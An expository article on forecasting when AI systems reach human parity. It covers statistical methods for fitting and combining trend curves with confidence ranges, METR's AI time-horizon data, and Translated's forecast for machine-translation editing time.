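METR showed in its study of modelling assumptions that the 12-hour estimate is fragile. It falls to 9 hours if the model is credited with every task under 15 minutes, because a few failures on trivial tasks flatten the fitted success curve and move its midpoint to longer tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks gives 7 hours 11 minutes. Errors in the human times probably inflate the estimate too, perhaps by around 30%, though METR could not rule out any value from zero to 60%. But even the bottom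 of the interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling of the S-curve.

The seven-month exponential was too low as well. Extended from GPT-5 in August 2025, it gives a horizon of about four hours for February 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at about 3.5 months, which would give seven and a half hours. It forecast a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a large share of developers' compute and could no longer grow so fast. An S-curve cannot represent this slowdown, because horizons would keep growing without a ceiling. Even after the slowdown, two years at the faster pace would leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend predicts.

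### Two S-curves multiplied

Ge and colleagues also built a second model, with an explanation behind it. It splits a system's horizon into a base capability, from pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, and a reasoning capability:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. In the fit, base capability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning capability was projected to reach its own on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. Its squared error was 203.69, lower than the exponential's but much higher than the simple S-curve's.

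Apparently exponential growth can come from a series of technologies, each taking over as the last runs out. Ge and colleagues proved this for a simplified case, the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. In their model, growth continues until the last inflection point and then stops. This plateau is an assumption of the model, which doesn't include the next technology. They say the forecast depends on whether there will be another breakthrough as large as reasoning, which can't be determined from the horizon data.

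The simplified case also fits METR's data badly after 2024, when percentage growth rises. The logarithm of an S-curve only bends downwards, so the percentage growth of a product of S-curves can only fall. The fitted model allows a rise because its reasoning term switches on partway through, which makes it the more credible of the two.

The second model has had no proper test on METR's plot. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that the plot ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, a few weeks before the two forecasts were due to diverge. Opus 4.6 was well above both forecasts. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported rapid improvement, on other measures, in the abilities that matter most for AI research. This is some evidence against a plateau beginning in the summer.

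Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results on 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose nearly linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. They do not dispute that horizons grew exponentially. But the flat stretch covers GPT-4 and its immediate successors, so the time-horizon plot probably overstates how much ability grew in those years compared with the period since. If anything, this weakens the case that ability was levelling off in 2025.

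Ge and colleagues say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to forecast a plateau, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. The version for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, *Position*, has the firmer subtitle *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but it keeps that aim and adds a call for better ways of evaluating forecasts. Two reasonable fits of the same curve to much the same data put the inflection point years apart. That is enough to show the forecasts are fragile, but not to support a claim as strong as the subtitle.

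### Missed plateaus and Lindy's law

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to the first version in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential eventually bends, but argues that forecasters tend to place the bend at the time of their forecast. He notes that the United Nations repeatedly predicted that birth rates would soon stop falling, and official forecasts repeatedly predicted that solar installations would level off, but both trends continued. His top example is the S-curve of Ge and colleagues, because the next model to come out landed far above it.

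He proposes that anyone who expects a plateau should either model what drives the trend, including data centres and algorithmic progress, or fall back on a default called Lindy's law: a process of unknown workings will last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning treats the present as a random moment in the life of the trend. If the trend has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next x years is

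x / (T + x)

Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, so T is 7. The chance of an end within two years is 2/9, or 22%, and there is an even chance that the trend lasts another seven. (He calls seven years the average, but it is the median. The average is infinite under this formula.)

The criticism of the S-curve is fair, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the essay's title suggests. The failure of one early plateau call rules out a ceiling of three or four hours, but not a ceiling of a hundred hours or a slowdown in 2028, because a trend that will bend in 2028 would also look unbroken in early 2026. The birth-rate and solar examples don't show how often such calls fail, since Alexander picked them as famous mistakes. His essay also includes the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped, so a well-timed plateau call would have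 been correct there.

Lindy's law is a better default than an estimated inflection point, but like a power law in time, it is sensitive to the choice of starting date. Counting from 2017, which Alexander also mentions, lowers the chance that the trend ends within two years to 18%. Counting from 2024, when time horizons began to grow faster, raises it to 50%. The law also does not predict whether growth will slow down or speed up when the trend ends. METR's seven-month doubling trend had lasted about five years by 2024, when growth sped up.

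Alexander offers Lindy's law only for a process nobody understands, but forecasters know something about AI. For instance, the spending projections that Whitfill and colleagues used show compute growth slowing from about 2028. Forecasters can check a reason like this as the date approaches, and it should outweigh both Lindy's law and a bend that a curve-fitting program has found in seven or fifteen data points.

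### Four trends that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to infer the curve's shape from the data. It reanalyses METR's results on individual tasks using a method from educational testing, in which the chance of success depends on the gap between an AI model's ability and a task's difficulty. Unlike METR's standard method, it allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. The analyst assumed that ability follows one of four trends over time and estimated the trend, abilities and difficulties together with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each quantity.

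A linear trend in ability corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon, with a doubling time of about 4.3 months in this fit. A quadratic trend accelerates, a power law can speed up or slow down, and the saturating trend is an S-curve with a ceiling on ability. The table gives the mean date at which each trend reaches a horizon of one month and of 125 years. One prominent forecast associates the 125-year horizon with an automated programmer.

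| Trend in ability | Constants | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never | None |

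The four trends fit the existing data about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about 6 points, too little to favour any of them. The scores come from leaving out single results throughout the record instead of the latest ones, so even a clear winner would not have been shown to forecast well. Despite the similar fits, the trends' forecasts differ. The linear and quadratic dates for reaching 125 years are 31 months apart, and the saturating trend almost never gets there.

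The fitted power law accelerated, which is evidence against growth having already become slower than exponential by early 2026. The data can't rule out a saturating trend, because its bend could come after the latest results. They also can't rule out a trend that goes to infinity at a finite date. When the analyst fitted one, the estimated date hardly moved from the range assumed at the start.

Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that the analysis omitted older models, back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that the linear trend and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the full period best. After the analyst added the older models, the tie remained, with scores now within about 3 points of one another. However, no single smooth trend fit the change of pace around 2024 well.

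The intervals in the table are too narrow, as the analyst says, because the model treats the human times as exact. METR estimates that about 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of the true task length, and that 80% of expert guesses, which it used where it had no timings, are within a factor of four. METR had timed people on only five tasks of eight hours or more, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

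Requiring 80% success instead of 50% shifts the dates noticeably, but less than the choice of trend does. At 80% success on a randomly chosen task of a given length, the linear trend reaches the 125-year horizon in August 2034 and the quadratic in December 2030. These dates depend on the analyst's disputed estimate that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is about 5 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 42. A statistician who works with METR suspected that the analysis had counted errors in the guessed task lengths as real differences in difficulty, which lowers the estimated horizon.

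The first useful test of the trends would come when a model approaches a one-month horizon, which the quadratic trend reaches ten months before the linear one. METR's suite could not detect the difference, because a working month is about 170 hours and the longest task in the suite is under 30.

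## Putting a range on the parity date

A forecaster who cannot tell which trend is right can still publish a useful parity date if it comes with a range that reflects the uncertainty. Part of that uncertainty comes from the fit itself.

### From a fitted line to a date

Once a transformation g has made the curve straight, the fitted line is g(y) = a + bt, where y is the score and t is time. The line reaches the parity line P at

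T = (g(P) − a) / b

The scores are noisy, so both a and b are uncertain. The delta method, a standard approximation, gives the variance of the date:

Var(T) ≈ [Var(a) + T²·Var(b) + 2T·Cov(a, b)] / b²

The uncertainty in the slope b counts for more as T grows, and a shallow slope magnifies every error.

In the 40-60-90 example, the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% has a = 0.405 and b = 0.811, counting time from the second reading, so T is 2.2 years. If each score comes from a 200-item test, item sampling gives each log-odds a standard error of 0.144. Var(a) and the covariance are then both 0.021, and Var(b) is twice that because the slope is the difference between two noisy readings. The formula gives T a variance of 0.48 and a standard error of 0.69 years. The usual 95% range, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 0.9 to 3.6 years.

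### Why the range is lopsided

That range is symmetric, but the real uncertainty is skewed toward later dates because T is a distance divided by a slope. Parity takes 2.2 years at the estimated slope, 4.4 years if the true slope is 0.4 lower, and 1.5 years if it is 0.4 higher.

Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, recommends Fieller's method for such cases. It keeps every date t that satisfies

(g(P) − a − bt)² ≤ z²·[Var(a) + t²·Var(b) + 2t·Cov(a, b)]

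where z is 1.96 for a 95% range. Hirschberg describes a graphical equivalent, which in this case means drawing the confidence band around the fitted line and reading off the dates where its two edges cross the parity line. The table applies both methods to the logistic curve for tests of different lengths.

| Items in the test | Delta method, years to parity | Fieller's method, years to parity |
|---|---|---|
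| 1,000 | 1.6 to 2.8 | 1.7 to 3.0 |
| 200 | 0.9 to 3.6 | 1.3 to 4.9 |
| 100 | 0.3 to 4.1 | 1.1 to 8.5 |
| 40 | −0.8 to 5.2 | 0.7 to never |

With 1,000 items, the delta method and Fieller's method give nearly the same range. With 40 items, the delta method's range includes dates before the second reading, when the system scored only 60%. Fieller's range has no upper end, because the slope is less than 1.96 standard errors above zero, so the range must allow for a flat line, which never reaches parity. There is about a 4% chance that the true slope is zero or negative.

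A reliable method must sometimes give an unlimited range because, according to a theorem Franz cites, any method that always gives finite limits for a ratio can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence. This also applies to the ordinary bootstrap, in which the forecaster refits the curve to many resampled versions of the data. A forecaster who discards the resamples with a falling trend leaves out the chance that scores never reach parity.

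### How much the parity line matters

The human score is uncertain too. The effect of a small change in the parity line is dT/dy = g′(y)/b, which for a logistic curve with ceiling K is

dT/dy = K / (b·y·(K − y))

With K = 1 and b = 0.81 a year, raising the parity line delays parity by about 0.14 years per point at 90% and 0.63 years per point at 98%. The full step from 98% to 99% delays it by 0.87 years, because the rate rises along the way. With a ceiling of 92% and the slope refitted, the rate at 90% is 0.57 years per point. On a straight line gaining 20 points a year, it is 0.05 years per point everywhere.

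To include the baseline's error, the forecaster adds g′(P)²·Var(P) inside the square brackets of the variance formula. A human score of 90% on 200 items has a standard error of 2.1 points, which adds an error of 0.29 years to the parity date. This raises the date's standard error only from 0.69 to 0.75 years, because the squares of independent errors add. The adjustment covers sampling error in the items but not the choice of people, which can move the baseline by far more than two points.

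### What a textbook interval leaves out

A parity date can be wrong because of noise around the curve, because the forecaster chose the wrong curve, or because the inputs that drive progress change. The ranges above cover only the noise. They assume the logistic curve is right and progress will continue as before.

Intervals that leave out other sources of uncertainty are usually too narrow. Rob Hyndman's *Prediction intervals too narrow* (R-bloggers) reports that nominal 95% intervals from one common family of time-series models covered only 71% to 87% of later values. Chatfield's *Prediction Intervals* (1998) describes a reanalysis of ten models that used data up to 1980 to forecast the 1990 price of oil. None of their intervals contained the actual price. Only about 20% of the total variance was uncertainty within the selected model, so an interval reflecting the total variance would have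 been more than twice as wide. Chatfield also cites a test on growth curves, the family that includes the logistic, in which bootstrapped intervals were "far too narrow".

In METR's time horizon data, the choice of trend can move a forecast date much more than uncertainty about a single model's horizon. When METR tried eleven other ways of fitting Claude Opus 4.6's success rates, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5, which moves a date by about two and a half months if horizons double every 4.3 months. The confidence interval for a model's horizon often spans a factor of two in each direction, or about four months at the same doubling time. Choosing between two trends that fit METR's data equally well moved the forecast date of the 125-year horizon by 31 months.

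Past forecasts of other technologies give a rough idea of the total error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, made thousands of forecasts of the costs of 53 technologies, each using only the data available at the time. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift, so that a bad year sets the trend back permanently. Ordinary regression treats it as a temporary dip. If the yearly changes have standard deviation s, the variance of a forecast τ years ahead, fitted to m past changes, is

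s²·(τ + τ²/m)

The first term is accumulated noise, and the second is the error in the estimated slope. When s is estimated from a short record, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated s², is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3).

On average, s was about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly improvement. If the same relationship held for a benchmark's error rate, s would be 0.33 for the exponential decay in the running example, where the logarithm of the error rate falls by 0.405 a year. With the slope estimated from five past changes, the standard error of the parity date, which is 3.4 years away, would be about 1.9 years. Even if the slope were known exactly, the standard error would be 1.5 years.

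This method allows for some changes of trend, because the historical costs include them, but it is still likely to be optimistic for AI. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because those showed no significant improvement, which removes many of the trends that failed. Costs also have no limit comparable to the 100% ceiling on scores.

A formula based on past scores cannot account for a future change in inputs, such as slower compute growth. To cover such changes, a forecaster can give a separate date for each plausible path of inputs. Whitfill and colleagues published a web tool that does this for time horizons. The user enters future compute, in operations or dollars, and the tool returns the corresponding horizons.

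Personal judgement is not a reliable way to set the range. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, on Planned Obsolescence, discusses a forecast from 14 January 2026 that put the longest time horizon at the end of the year at 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The next month, after the result for Opus 4.6, the same forecaster guessed over 100 hours. One result above an 80th percentile is not surprising, since it should happen one time in five, but Chatfield reports that judgemental intervals are generally too narrow.

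### Combining curves

To include uncertainty about which curve to use, the forecaster can fit several and give each a weight. Toxicologists have a similar problem when they estimate the dose at which a fitted curve reaches a set level of harm. European food-safety guidance adopted a weighted average of the doses from several curves in 2017, according to *A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts et al., 2026).

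Parity dates don't average so easily, because the average of 2.2 years, 3.4 years and never is never. It is better to average probabilities. For each curve, the chance of having reached parity by time t is approximately

Φ[(a + bt − g(P)) / SE(a + bt)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and SE(a + bt) is the standard error of the fitted line at that time. The next table does this for four curves through the 40% and 60% scores, again with 200 items per test.

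| Curve | Within 2 years | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 37% | 81% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Exponential decay of the error | 2% | 33% | 86% | 99% | over 99% |
| Exponential decay, floor of 8% | 0% | under 1% | 32% | 94% | over 99% |
| Logistic, ceiling 88% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All four, equal weights | 10% | 29% | 54% | 73% | 75% |
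| 10% on the last curve, 30% on each of the others | 12% | 34% | 65% | 88% | 90% |

With equal weights, the chance of "never" is 25% only because one of the four curves has a ceiling below 90%. Adding another such curve would raise it to 40%. The forecaster should instead set this probability directly, using evidence about the test. If an audit of the answer key suggests a one-in-ten chance that more than 10% of the items are unscorable, the last row applies. Its median is 3.9 years, the middle 60% of its distribution runs from 2.4 to 6.8 years, and a 95% range would have no upper end.

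Held-out scores can provide the other weights. The standard formula, from Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, minimises the variance of the combined error. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the curves' forecast errors and **1** is a column of ones, the weights are

w = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**)

When the errors are independent, each weight is proportional to one over that curve's error variance.

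Σ is hard to estimate from very few scores. Suppose the system scores 75% a year after the second reading. The four curves, in the order of the table, miss by 2.1, 1.7, 2.7 and 0.5 points. A forecaster who uses each squared miss as the variance would put 84% of the weight on the last curve and conclude that parity will probably never come. But a 75% score on 200 items has a standard error of about 3 points, which is larger than any of the four misses. Weighting each curve by exp(−miss²/2s²), with s = 3.1 points, gives weights between 21% and 30%.

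This helps explain why equal weights are hard to beat in practice. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes the "forecast combination puzzle", the finding that weights estimated to be optimal often do worse than equal ones. One explanation is that errors in estimating the weights do more harm than the optimization does good, especially when the best weights are nearly equal. Wang and colleagues report that an equal-weight average came third on yearly series in the M4 forecasting competition.

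With equal weights, though, the result depends on which curves the forecaster includes. If there are five slightly different S-curves and one exponential decay, the S-curves get five-sixths of the total weight. *Technological Forecasting*, a study of 29 growth curves, sorts them into three classes by when they bend, and finds on simulated data that identifying the right class is easier than identifying the best curve. A forecaster can therefore divide the weight among the classes first, and then among the curves in each class.

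Combining curves cannot remove an error they share. If the 60% score was lucky, every date in the table is too early, and an error in the human baseline would affect all of them. Wang and colleagues warn that combining forecasts helps little when they are based on much the same information, as curves fitted to one set of scores are.

An analyst can also set the weights using arguments about the causes of progress. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives the example of someone who believes in accelerating growth and splits the weight equally between the quadratic and power-law trends. This forecast is legitimate, but it gives no weight to steady exponential growth or a plateau, which fit the data about as well. Readers need to see the weights to know how much the date depends on such a belief.

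### What to publish with the date

Chatfield advises forecasters to state the assumptions behind an interval, and prefers 90% or 80% intervals to 95% ones because the extremes are the least trustworthy. The table lists what should accompany a parity date, using the last row of the combination above.

| Item | What to state | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Test, version, number of items, dates, and which systems count | Record scores of 40% and 60%, a year apart, on 200 items |
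| Baseline | Who the people were, their conditions, and the error in their score | 90%, with a standard error of 2.1 points |
| Limit | The attainable limit and the evidence for it | 100%, 92% or 88%, with a one-in-ten chance that it is below 90% |
| Axis | Time or compute, and what it assumes about inputs | Calendar time, assuming that progress keeps its present pace |
| Curves tried | Every curve, including rejected ones, with weights | Two logistic curves and two exponential decays, weighted 10% and 30% as above; straight line and exponential growth rejected for passing 100% |
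| Held-out error | The miss in points and in years, next to a no-change forecast | None, because there are only two scores |
| Range | Median, interval, chance of never, and dates under other input paths | 3.9 years, 60% range 2.4 to 6.8, 10% never; exponential-decay date moves from 3.4 to 6.0 years if compute growth halves from fivefold to 2.5-fold |

The forecast should also include the date it was made, because new data can change it quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for an automated programmer moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months. The group had switched to a new version of METR's data and added three models, and the forecaster had shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

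## Case: the time needed to edit machine translation

Few published parity dates come with enough detail to check, but one forecast in machine translation does, and its date has almost arrived. In September 2022 Marco Trombetti, the chief executive of Translated, a translation company in Rome, told a conference of machine-translation specialists that professional translators were correcting machine output faster every year. If the trend held, correcting a machine's translation would soon take them no longer than checking a colleague's. Translated calls this parity point the "singularity" in translation.

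Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* defines time to edit as the time a translator spends on a segment of text, usually a sentence, divided by the number of words in the segment. The average fell from about 3.5 seconds a word in 2015 to 2 seconds when the forecast came out, according to TNW's *AI translation firm unveils 'world-first' timeline to singularity* (2023). The parity line is 1 second a word, Translated's figure for how long a professional takes to approve a perfect translation.

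The forecast is a straight line. The average fell by 1.5 seconds in seven years, or 0.21 seconds a year, so the last second takes another 4.7 years. Counting from mid-2022, that gives early 2027. Translated's own chart has more readings than the two used here, and the published dates are slightly later. *The Great Gap*, Warner's magazine feature on the forecast, puts the crossing around 2028, and a company spokesman in the article allowed for 2027 or 2029. A reading of 2.1 seconds in 2022 instead of 2.0 would move the straight line's crossing to 2028.

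In the news report *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance*, Warner puts the average editing time at just over 2 seconds and says it is falling by a little more than a tenth of a second a year. At that pace it would reach 1 second in the early 2030s, but the report gives 2027 or 2028.

### What the average covers

The data are records of over 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelance translators working in Matecat, Translated's editing software. Trombetti told Slator (2022), a news service for the language industry, that about 10,000 people produced 90% of the data. That sample is still large enough to make random noise in the average negligible. The filters and the changing mix of work affect the average much more.

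Translated dropped every sentence that the translator left unchanged, on the grounds that such sentences carry no information about time to edit. Of all the filters, this one most affects the comparison with the parity line, because the curve now covers only edited sentences and the 1-second line describes sentences that need no editing. A translator has to read a sentence before correcting it, so edited sentences should take longer than 1 second unless they are unusually easy. Taken literally, this means the lowest value the filtered average can reach is somewhat above the parity line, so the average will never cross it.

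The filter also hides progress, because better systems produce more sentences that need no editing. Suppose that approving an unchanged sentence takes 1 second a word. In the first year, translators leave 30% of the text unchanged and spend 2.0 seconds a word on the rest. Some years later, they leave 60% unchanged and spend 2.2 seconds a word on the rest, because only the harder text still needs editing.

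| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Text left unchanged | 30% | 60% |
| Average with the filter | 2.0 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| Average over all sentences | 1.7 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

The filtered average, which leaves out untouched segments, rises even though the system has improved. Phrase, which makes translation software, includes untouched segments in its averages for this reason. In the example in its *Where Machine Beats Memory in Translation Speed*, the average with those segments included falls from 4.8 to 3.6 seconds as the system improves.

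Translated also removed sentences that took more than 10 seconds a word, as likely interruptions or unusually hard text. This lowers the whole curve, especially the early part, since slow sentences were presumably more common when the systems were worse. But it hardly changes the projected parity date. If the filter cut 6% of the words in 2015 and 2% in 2022, at an average of 20 seconds a word, the unfiltered times would be 4.5 and 2.4 seconds a word, and a straight line through them would reach 1 second about two months sooner.

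Jobs for large customers are missing as well. They use customised systems and large stores of past translations, and Translated says that their time to edit is far better than average. Leaving them out makes the years easier to compare, but it makes the forecast too late for the customers who buy the most translation. The forecast may be too early for other languages, because the sample covers only English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. Trombetti told TNW that the forecast applies to "the top 10 languages", and Warner's feature includes Chinese, but the data support neither extension. Trombetti did say that parity may never come for some rare languages.

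The translation engines and Matecat both changed while the average fell. Translators could choose their own engine, and they moved from Google's statistical system to its neural one and then, from 2018, to Translated's own ModernMT, which learns from their corrections. Translated expected a visible drop with each new kind of system but saw none, which it attributes to translators switching at different times. It considers the effect of improvements to Matecat negligible, partly because the time needed to approve a perfect translation has stayed stable. This is good evidence that checking has not become faster, but weak evidence about correcting, where better software would help.

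### Why average speeds mislead

An average can also fall because the mix of translators, languages and texts has changed. *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) provides the best outside evidence on how much these matter. It covers 90 million words that 879 linguists handled for another company, TranslateMedia, between January 2019 and June 2021. Most of the texts were marketing copy in 11 language pairs. Post-editing (correcting machine output) was on average 66% faster than translating from scratch, but the results ranged from 130% faster for English to French to 7% slower for English to Swedish.

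In English to Polish, post-editing looked 18% faster on average than human translation until Terribile separated out the extreme values. These were 11% of the post-editing jobs and averaged 2,522 words an hour. The other 89% averaged 520 words an hour, slightly slower than human translation at 544. At least one of the extreme values, 9,721 words an hour, was impossible, because the linguist changed about a fifth of the text but would barely have had time to read both texts at top reading speed.

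A change in the mix of languages could bend the trend in editing time even if the machine translation stayed the same. The middle half of post-editing jobs ran at 480 to 1,310 words an hour for English to German and 800 to 1,610 for English to French, so a company's average time per word would fall if its work shifted from German to French. Translated's six languages include both, and its report doesn't break the results down by language.

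Converting an average speed into a time per word also doesn't give the average time. If two equally long jobs go at 600 and 3,600 words an hour, their mean speed is 2,100 words an hour, which converts to 1.7 seconds a word. But the jobs take 6 seconds and 1 second a word, so their mean time is 3.5 seconds. A forecaster therefore cannot turn Terribile's average speeds into average editing times, although quartiles convert safely because the jobs keep the same order from fastest to slowest.

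Terribile's results do support Translated's choice to measure time. Many companies instead use edit distance, which counts the characters a linguist changes. Edit distance correlated moderately with post-editing speed (−0.37, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation), and the correlation weakened to −0.19 when the count included text reused from earlier translations. Trombetti's explanation is that a one-character correction can take a lot of thought, and that an awkward sentence takes time to approve even if nobody changes it.

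### Is one second the right line?

Translated uses two definitions of parity as if they were the same. In its report, a machine's translation must take no longer to check than a colleague's translation that needs no editing. In the Slator interview, Trombetti gives a simpler definition, that a professional would take less time to edit the machine's output than to edit another professional's. Because colleagues make mistakes, the second definition allows more editing time and gives an earlier parity date.

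TranslateMedia's workflow gives a rough idea of the difference, because a second linguist revised every translation. The table converts Terribile's speeds for the middle half of jobs into seconds per word.

| Task | Words per hour | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|
| Translating from scratch | 330–820 | 4.4–10.9 |
| Post-editing machine output | 530–1,440 | 2.5–6.8 |
| Revising a human translation | 1,200–3,870 | 0.9–3.0 |
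| Revising a post-edited translation | 1,990–5,540 | 0.6–1.8 |

One second a word is 3,600 words an hour, near the fast end of the range for revising a human translation. By that comparison the parity line is too strict, and about 1.5 seconds would be closer to the time people take to revise a colleague's real work. But Translated's editors are also faster than TranslateMedia's, or its filters make them look so. Translated's straight line passes through 2.5 seconds in spring 2020, and only the fastest quarter of TranslateMedia's post-editing jobs took less time per word than that. The two companies agree well in proportion, since post-editing took TranslateMedia's linguists roughly 2.3 to 2.7 times as long as revising a human translation, and Translated's 2.5 seconds was 2.5 times its parity line. The 1-second line is therefore plausible for Translated's own translators, and a forecaster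 should try 1.5 seconds as well.

The last row is a reason for caution about any such line, because the time a person takes to check a translation depends on more than its quality. Revisers worked 38% faster on average on post-edited text than on human translations, although the company asked for the same quality in both. Terribile suggests that they may have taken less care over work they thought inferior, or that the texts sent for post-editing may have been simpler.

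Time to edit also has a lower limit. People read about 200 to 330 words a minute, according to research that Terribile cites, so reading the source and the translation once each takes 0.4 to 0.6 seconds a word. Professionals looking for errors presumably read more slowly. The attainable limit must therefore lie between about 0.4 seconds and the 1 second that Translated measured, or a little higher if unedited sentences are excluded. Translated's *Time to Edit (TTE)*, a later page on its website, nonetheless describes singularity as the point where time to edit "approaches zero", which no human reader could manage.

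Time to edit is also only part of a translator's day. At 2 seconds a word, eight hours would produce 14,400 words, but Slator's *Human Translation Speed 2023* gives up to 7,000 words a day for post-editing. The rest of the day presumably goes on research, instructions, breaks and a second read. If those still took the same time, cutting time to edit from 2 seconds to 1 would raise daily output from 7,000 words to about 9,200, whereas Trombetti expected productivity to double.

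### The case for a straight line

Translated had a commercial interest in this forecast. It sells human translation and owns ModernMT, and Translated (2022) estimated that singularity would bring ten times as many requests for professional translation and at least a hundred times the demand for machine translation. ModernMT's *The March Towards AI Singularity and Why It Matters* uses the same chart to recommend the product. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and hardly anyone else could have collected them. But the company chose the filters, the parity line and the curve, and it published the trend as a chart without a table of values, so outsiders can't refit it properly.

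It explains the straight line by proposing that each unit of progress needs exponentially more resources than the last, and that resources have been growing exponentially. It cites computing power that doubles every two years, a 6.2% annual increase in the number of words translated, and a 44-fold improvement in the efficiency of machine-learning algorithms between 2012 and 2019.

Another translation company, Logrus Global, replies in *The path to signularity [sic] is not linear* that the trend must flatten, because the cost of an AI system grows exponentially as developers try to halve its error rate. It had compared two translation models, one with 7.6 million parameters and one with 4.7 billion. After fine-tuning, the small model scored 0.49 on hLEPOR, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation, and the large one, about 600 times the size, scored 0.60. Logrus Global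 concludes that singularity may never come.

Translated and Logrus Global both say that progress takes exponentially more resources, but they get different curves because Translated measures progress in seconds of editing time saved and Logrus Global measures it in halvings of editing time. As long as resources grow at a constant percentage rate, the first measure gives a straight line over time and the second gives exponential decay, as with training compute.

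Translated's own figures show how much the choice of curve affects the forecast. Doubling compute every two years for seven years gives an 11-fold increase, which combines with the 44-fold gain in algorithms to give a roughly 500-fold increase in effective compute. If that increase cut editing time from 3.5 to 2 seconds, the straight line implies that cutting it to 1 second would take a further 63-fold increase, while exponential decay towards zero implies a 2,200-fold increase. Both curves fit the 3.5- and 2-second figures equally well.

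Logrus Global's evidence is weak. Two models cannot show that a curve bends, since that takes at least three points. hLEPOR is also a poor guide near human quality, because a perfect translation can differ from the reference. Logrus Global's remark that many different curves would fit the same chart is stronger, though it is hard to reconcile with the company's certainty about the shape. The held-out tests described earlier better support the general point about halving. The scaling curves that predicted best in those tests all had an error floor, and error above a floor tends to shrink in proportion.

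Whatever its shape was up to 2022, the trend in editing time can't stay linear. The straight line, extended past 1 second, reaches zero editing time by late 2031. By Translated's own measurement, the limit on editing time is 1 second, so the company couldn't reasonably defend the line by saying that it needs to hold only that far. That defence would be reasonable if the limit were well below 1 second.

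### Refitting the two readings

The next table shows eight curves fitted to the same two readings, 3.5 seconds in mid-2015 and 2.0 in mid-2022. The exponential curves differ in the limit they approach. The logistic curve falls from 4 seconds to 0.8. The power laws approach zero and differ only in the date from which they count time, either mid-2011, when Translated standardised the measure, or mid-2014, when it released Matecat to the public. The second and third columns give each curve's predictions for dates other than the two fitted ones.

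| Curve | Mid-2017 | Mid-2026 | Reaches 1.5 seconds | Reaches 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2024.8 | 2027.2 |
| Logistic, from 4 to 0.8 seconds | 3.2 | 1.3 | 2024.9 | 2029.5 |
| Exponential towards 0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2026.1 | 2031.2 |
| Exponential towards 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2026.6 | 2033.6 |
| Exponential towards 0.8 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 2027.2 | 2038.0 |
| Exponential towards 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 2027.8 | Never (within 10% by 2040.1) |
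| Power law from mid-2011 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2030.0 | About 2050 |
| Power law from mid-2014 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2037.8 | About 2120 |

Translated's date is the earliest of the eight. For the curves that bend, the date depends mostly on the limit. The evidence for the limit is a reading speed at the low end and the company's own 1 second at the high end. A limit of 0.5 seconds gives 2033 and a limit of 0.8 seconds gives 2038, and the two readings don't favour either limit.

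Warner's news report gives one more reading for the early years, about 3 seconds in 2017. This fits the straight line and all four exponentials, and counts mildly against the power laws. It can't separate the line from the exponentials, because they are within 0.2 seconds of one another in that year. A transcript of Trombetti's Slator interview also gives 4.55 seconds for 2007. That would favour an S-shaped decline, but the figure predates the standardised measure by four years and may be a transcription error, so it's safer to ignore it.

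The logistic date is uncertain because the curve's upper end is a guess. Raising the upper end from 4 to 6 seconds moves the date from 2029.5 to 2033.5. A natural upper end would be the time it takes to translate from scratch, since an editor given hopeless output will start again. At TranslateMedia, translating from scratch took 4.4 seconds or more in three-quarters of jobs.

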